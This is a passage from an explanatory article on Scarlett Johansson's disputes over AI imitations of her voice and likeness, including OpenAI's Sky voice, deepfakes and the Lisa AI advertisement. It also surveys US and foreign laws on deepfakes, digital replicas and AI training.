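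The case would probably have depended on whether OpenAI deliberately imitated Johansson. The singers in both earlier cases had direct proof of imitation. Hedwig had been told to copy a record, and Carter's employers had discussed how much he sounded like Waits. The *Post* found nothing comparable for Sky, and the actress was using her own voice, which is not imitation even if she happens to sound like a star.

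The strongest argument for Johansson is one Noonan used against Ford's agency, that it would not have asked Midler to sing if her voice had no value to it. Altman asked Johansson twice and then posted "her". Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, compared her situation to Midler's and thought she might have a strong case. But the agency hired Hedwig after Midler refused, whereas OpenAI had already hired and recorded its actress when Johansson refused. The argument is therefore weaker against OpenAI's casting than against its demonstration.

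Sky was also a product feature rather than a conventional advertisement, and OpenAI could have argued that choosing a chatbot's voice is different from following a celebrity's recommendation. But the company showed Sky off in a demonstration meant to promote GPT-4o, and planned to offer the new voice mode first to paying subscribers. The Waits court described the right more broadly, as control over the commercial use of one's identity, and a promotional demonstration easily fits that description.

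The Lanham Act might have given her a stronger claim. Under it, jurors ask whether ordinary consumers would probably be confused about who performed or whether that person endorses the product. They weigh intent along with other evidence, so she would not have needed to prove that OpenAI planned to imitate her. Altman's post would have helped her most here, because it linked the product to her film when it launched. OpenAI's best answer would have been that it never used her name and that people who merely thought of *Her* were not deceived.

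Johansson had an arguable case, but it was seriously weak on whether OpenAI intended to imitate her voice. If she had sued, her lawyers could have demanded OpenAI's internal messages about the casting and the demonstration, which could have strengthened or defeated her case.

### Since the withdrawal

By early December 2026, no lawsuit or settlement had become public, and OpenAI had not announced that Sky would return. Johansson's lawyers had asked OpenAI to explain exactly how it made the voice. Without a trial, the fullest public accounts are still the company's own timeline and the *Post*'s reporting.

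Altman commented again at a conference about a week after her statement. "It's not her voice. It's not supposed to be," he said, adding that people would always argue about whether two voices are alike.

Johansson explained further in a July 2024 interview with Maureen Dowd of *The New York Times*. She said that she had "actively avoided" the public conversation about AI and that this made being dragged into it more disturbing. The News International's *Scarlett Johansson explains why she turned down OpenAI's chatbot job offer* quotes her as saying that she had not wanted to be at the forefront of the technology and that the job "went against my core values". When Dowd asked whether Altman would make a good Marvel villain, Johansson replied, "I guess he would — maybe with a robotic arm" (Fortune, 2024).

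When OpenAI released a new voice model, GPT-Live-1, in July 2026, Wright (2026) recalled in *The Future Is Always Listening* that the company's earlier assistant "sounded suspiciously similar" to Johansson, which is a fair description.

Other accounts claim more than the evidence supports. *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel* (Gerut, 2024) called Sky "essentially her vocal clone", but the evidence points to a soundalike. The article appeared on the day of Johansson's statement, before the *Post* published its findings. W Magazine's *Why Scarlett Johansson Was “Shocked and Angered” by OpenAI’s Latest Voice Feature* reversed the order of events by saying that OpenAI hired a soundalike after Johansson refused, which makes the story look much more like Midler's than it was. In August 2026, more than two years after the casting records became public, TechRadar's *When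 I heard the released demo, I was shocked, angered* still described the episode as an "impersonation" and grouped it with deepfakes.

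## What has she said and done about deepfakes and AI law?

In 2018, Johansson told a reporter that legal action over deepfake pornography was pointless, but by 2025 she was urging the US government to pass laws limiting the use of AI. In January 2026 she signed a campaign against training AI on artists' work without permission. Congress has since made it a crime to publish the kind of fake she described in 2018, but her other complaints still depend mostly on state law.

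### "A useless pursuit"

*The Washington Post* interviewed Johansson for its 30 December 2018 investigation of pornographic deepfakes. Over the previous year, people had put her face into dozens of sex scenes. One video, falsely described as leaked footage, had more than 1.5 million views on a large pornography site, according to *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women*, *The Philadelphia Inquirer*'s reprint of the story.

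She called legal action "a useless pursuit", partly because the videos cross borders. She said she might get a site taken down in the United States, but Germany might have different rules. Owning the copyright in a photograph did not settle the matter abroad. She had tried many times. She also thought a celebrity could pay for better security but could not prevent a forgery, since "nothing can stop someone from cutting and pasting my image" onto another body.

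Johansson believed the fakes hurt her less than they would hurt other women, because people assume a film star isn't really in a pornographic video. The *Post*'s other cases support her view. One man supplied 491 photographs of a woman in her forties, many from her Facebook page, and volunteers on a deepfake site delivered a video two days later. She feared for her marriage and career and tried to find the man, but his account had vanished. In India, police refused to file a report for the journalist Rana Ayyub after a fake sex video of her spread alongside rape threats. 404 Media later drew a similar contrast between stars and people without their money or professional power, and interviewed a woman who "literally felt buried" by AI-made intimate images. But fame did not fully protect Johansson, since the most-watched fake was circulating as real.

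Lawyers disagreed about whether the law itself was the obstacle. Experts told the *Post* that the First Amendment might protect deepfakes as new creations built from public photographs. TheWrap relayed another difficulty, that a fake nude exposes nothing real and so doesn't violate someone's privacy the way a leaked photograph does. Fortune (2019), by contrast, said free-speech law was unlikely to be a serious problem for victims, but that they would still have few practical ways to remove a video or punish its maker. Johansson's pessimism was therefore more justified about enforcement than about the law. Danielle Citron, a law professor who also spoke to the *Post*, wanted a broader criminal statute with "real deterrents", a view Johansson later moved towards.

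### The Lisa AI advertisement

On 28 October 2023, a 22-second advertisement for Lisa AI: 90s Yearbook & Avatar, an app that makes AI portraits, appeared on X. The Independent's *Scarlett Johansson takes legal action against AI app that used her likeness* reports that it began with a real clip of Johansson on the set of *Black Widow*, introducing herself to viewers as "Scarlett". A graphic then covered her mouth, AI-generated pictures of her appeared, and an imitation of her voice recommended the app. The small print read, "It has nothing to do with this person."

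Her lawyer, Kevin Yorn, told *Variety* that they would respond "with all legal remedies that we will have". The advertisement disappeared, though the app stayed on sale.

The available evidence supports a cease-and-desist letter and a threat of further action, but not a lawsuit. According to Johansson's representatives in TheWrap's *Scarlett Johansson Sends Cease-and-Desist Letter to AI App That Used Her Likeness*, Yorn sent the app's makers a letter demanding that they stop. Many outlets reported a lawsuit instead. Tom's Guide's *Scarlett Johansson sues AI app maker for cloning her likeness* counted the dispute among a growing number of "AI-related lawsuits". An AI-generated database entry, OECD's *Scarlett Johansson Sues AI App for Unauthorized Voice and Image Cloning* (2023), stated that she "has filed a lawsuit", and The Washington Times (2025) still wrote that she had sued. None of them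 named a court or a case.

If she had sued, she would have had a much easier case than over Sky. California's publicity statute covers the use of a person's name, voice, photograph or likeness in advertising without consent. The Lisa AI advertisement used her first name and real footage of her, so she could have claimed under the statute even if a court had doubts about the voice clone. George Salinas, a lawyer, told Tom's Guide that the claim "should not be difficult" to prove. The disclaimer would have been a weak defence, because the statute requires her consent whether or not viewers believe she endorses the product.

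The case also shows a limit to her 2018 argument, because a company that sells an app through Apple and Google has to give customers some way to find it, so it can't vanish as easily as an anonymous man on a deepfake forum.

### From her own case to Congress

Johansson ended her May 2024 statement about Sky by asking for "appropriate legislation" to protect individual rights. On 5 June, Mace (2024), the Republican chair of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and information technology, invited her to testify at a hearing about deepfakes on 9 July. According to The Hill's *Nancy Mace invites Scarlett Johansson to testify on OpenAI’s ChatGPT assistant ‘Sky’*, a source close to Johansson said she would be abroad that day and could not attend.

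Johansson made her most forceful appeal in February 2025, in response to a video whose message she largely shared. The rapper Kanye West, now legally named Ye, had posted a series of antisemitic remarks and bought a Super Bowl advertisement for a website selling only a $20 T-shirt with a swastika on it. Guy Bar and Ori Bejerano, two Israeli marketers who specialise in AI, released a video in reply on 11 February. In it, about two dozen Jewish celebrities appear to wear T-shirts showing a raised middle finger, a Star of David and the name "Kanye". Johansson's double appears first, and the video also includes one of Sam Altman. None of the celebrities had agreed to take part.

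Bar told The Jerusalem Post that the video took 24 hours to make and had "no commercial element". KIRO 7's *Behind the viral, AI-generated video of celebrities condemning Kanye West's swastika T-shirt*, a Yahoo News report, quotes him calling it "an artistic and cultural statement" in a long tradition of art and satire about social problems. He also expected the people shown in it to identify with its message.

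Johansson replied on 12 February with a statement, which CBS News published in full in *Viral AI video depicts celebrities protesting Ye's antisemitic remarks*. She wrote that she was a Jewish woman with no tolerance for antisemitism, but she thought AI's potential to multiply hate speech was much more dangerous than any individual who takes responsibility for their own words. "We must call out the misuse of AI, no matter its messaging," she wrote, warning that people could otherwise lose track of what is real.

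Johansson seems to think that West at least spoke as himself, while a convincing fake attributes words or gestures to someone who never chose them. If people accept such fakes when they like the message, they will find it harder to object when they don't. Bar's good motives don't remove this problem, and neither does his guess that the celebrities would agree, because Johansson did agree about antisemitism and still did not want him to speak for her. Bar's better argument is that the video sold nothing. American law protects political expression much more strongly than it protects an advertisement for an app.

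Reports also differ on whether the makers told viewers that the video was fake. The Times of Israel's *In AI video, Jewish celebrities give Kanye West the middle finger* reported that Bejerano's post carried no AI label, though his account name ended in "ai". Three days after the release, Driver (2025), in *AI deepfake targets Kanye West after Nazi comments, swastika T-shirt*, found a notice on Bejerano's post and a list of AI tools under Bar's. Bejerano may have added his notice between the two reports. People were sharing the video elsewhere as the celebrities' real response to West, which is good evidence for Johansson's worry about reality. Others knew it was fake and liked it anyway, including the Jerusalem media personality Sarah Tuttle Singer, who wrote, "AI or not, I feel a little better."

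In the same statement, Johansson described a "1000 foot wave" of AI, called the US government "paralyzed", and urged it to make "legislation limiting AI use a top priority". She did not name a bill or say which uses she wanted to limit, so her words could cover anything from a ban on unauthorised replicas to broad restrictions on the technology.

### What Congress made illegal

The Senate passed the Take It Down Act the day after her statement. The bill already had support from both parties, and there is no sign that she influenced the vote. The House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

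The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-made images that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real ones. For a fake image of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Platforms that host users' posts must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress gave them a year to set up a removal process, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the requirement.

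This law covers the videos Johansson described in 2018 if someone publishes them now. It would not have helped her with the Lisa AI advertisement, Sky or the video about West, because none of them involved intimate images. It only partly addresses her complaint about borders. The removal rule is useful against a large platform with American offices even when nobody can identify who posted the video, but a site run from abroad may ignore it.

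### Tennessee and the NO FAKES Act

States have acted more often than Congress. According to a letter published by the office of Rep. Ross, a Democratic congresswoman, 44 states have laws protecting people from deepfakes. These laws vary widely, and many deal only with sexual images or elections.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024, is among the broadest laws on voices. It protects a voice that listeners can readily identify with a particular person, whether the recording contains the real voice or a simulation. California's statute did not help Bette Midler because it covered only her actual voice. The Lisa AI advertisement would clearly fall under the Tennessee law. Sky is a harder case because a court would have to decide whether listeners could readily identify the voice as Johansson's or only thought it was similar. The law also applies outside advertising, so it could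 cover the video about West, but it exempts uses that the First Amendment protects, including satire. Johansson could use the law only if her case had some connection to Tennessee.

The NO FAKES Act, which has gone through several versions since 2023, would create a similar right nationwide. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the latest version on 18 June 2026, according to *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (McDermott, 2026). That was the most recent advance reported, and the full Senate and the House still have to pass the bill before it can become law.

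The NO FAKES Act would give everyone, not only performers, a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Platforms would have to take down unlicensed replicas, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) put a platform's maximum liability at $750,000 per work and said the bill would require monitoring as well as removal on request. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor, presents it as protection for students and ordinary people as much as for artists. She said AI should not give scammers and predators "a free pass", according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026).

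This bill would also clearly cover the Lisa AI advertisement. It might help Johansson with Sky only if the voice was readily identifiable as hers, and OpenAI would answer that it was a replica of the actress it had hired. A law that stopped that actress from licensing her natural voice would protect Johansson but harm another performer.

The video about West is the hardest case, and it shows why the bill worries free-speech groups. The bill's 2025 version had exceptions for news, documentaries, criticism, satire and parody. Bar could claim the satire exception, but Johansson could reply that he was satirising West, not her, and had used her face only to make the message more persuasive. A judge might need months to settle that, but a platform has to decide quickly. If it risks a large penalty for leaving a video up but little for taking it down, it will tend to remove lawful videos as well.

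The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposes the bill. Writing for the group in *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argued that the bill would create "another layer of internet censorship" instead of targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas. This objection is stronger against the duties on platforms than against the right itself, because Congress could let people sue whoever makes or knowingly uses a replica without requiring platforms to monitor everyone's posts. But such a law would do little about anonymous makers, the problem Johansson faced in 2018.

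### Had other countries done more?

In a February 2025 statement, Johansson said that "several progressive countries" had responded responsibly to AI and that the United States had not. She didn't name the countries, but she was probably referring to the European Union, whose AI Act became law in 2024. Under the act, anyone who makes a deepfake with AI in a professional capacity must disclose that the content is artificial. Evidently artistic or satirical work also needs a disclosure, but it can be made in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

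The rule gives her argument limited support. The EU had passed it when she wrote, but it was not due to apply until August 2026. It also requires labels, while her main complaint was about consent. Under it, Bar and Bejerano could have used her face in Europe as long as they disclosed what they had done, although other European laws on privacy or image rights might have stopped them.

Britain and South Korea are better examples. England and Wales had made sharing sexual deepfakes a crime in January 2024, and South Korea had made even possessing or watching them a crime that September. But these laws deal with intimate images, the area where Congress was about to act. Britain has done less than Tennessee about other replicas. Bryant (2026), in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*, reported that the British actors' union Equity was still asking the government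 to introduce "personality rights" in November 2026, in an open letter with more than 6,000 signatures.

Her criticism of the direction of US federal policy was better supported. Calcalist's *Scarlett Johansson fights AI exploitation, but the US government looks away* noted that Trump had just cancelled his predecessor's main order on AI safety. Vice President JD Vance had warned a summit in Paris that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry". But her word "paralyzed" was too strong, because Congress was about to pass the Take It Down Act, and it overlooked action by the states.

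### "Stealing Isn't Innovation"

In January 2026 Johansson signed "Stealing Isn't Innovation", a campaign organised by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creators, unions and industry groups. About 700 people signed at first, and the total soon passed 800, according to TheWrap's *Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett Among 800 Creatives Condemning Big Tech*. The campaign accuses some of the biggest technology companies of building AI on American creators' work "without authorization or regard for copyright law", and calls this theft. It wants companies to buy licences and acknowledges that some already have.

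The campaign objects to companies training models on creators' work, which is a matter for copyright law even if a model never produces Johansson's face or voice. Her earlier complaints were about imitations of her, which fall under publicity and privacy law and need not copy any particular film. The campaign is also milder about AI than her 2025 statement, since it says that advanced AI can develop rapidly while respecting creators' rights.

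AI companies reply that training is fair use, the part of US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The companies argue that a model learns patterns from works to produce something new, a different purpose from selling the originals. Creators answer that the companies copy whole works, and that the output competes with the people who made those works.

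In June 2025, William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. That same month, Vince Chhabria, another federal judge in California, ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of harm to their market, but he thought that training without permission would be illegal in many cases. "Theft" is therefore a fair word for some of what the companies did to get their material, but neither ruling supports calling all training theft.

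Winning this argument might not give Johansson much control over her own work. Film studios usually own the copyright in their films, so Disney could license *Black Widow* for AI training without her permission unless her contract or a union agreement said otherwise.
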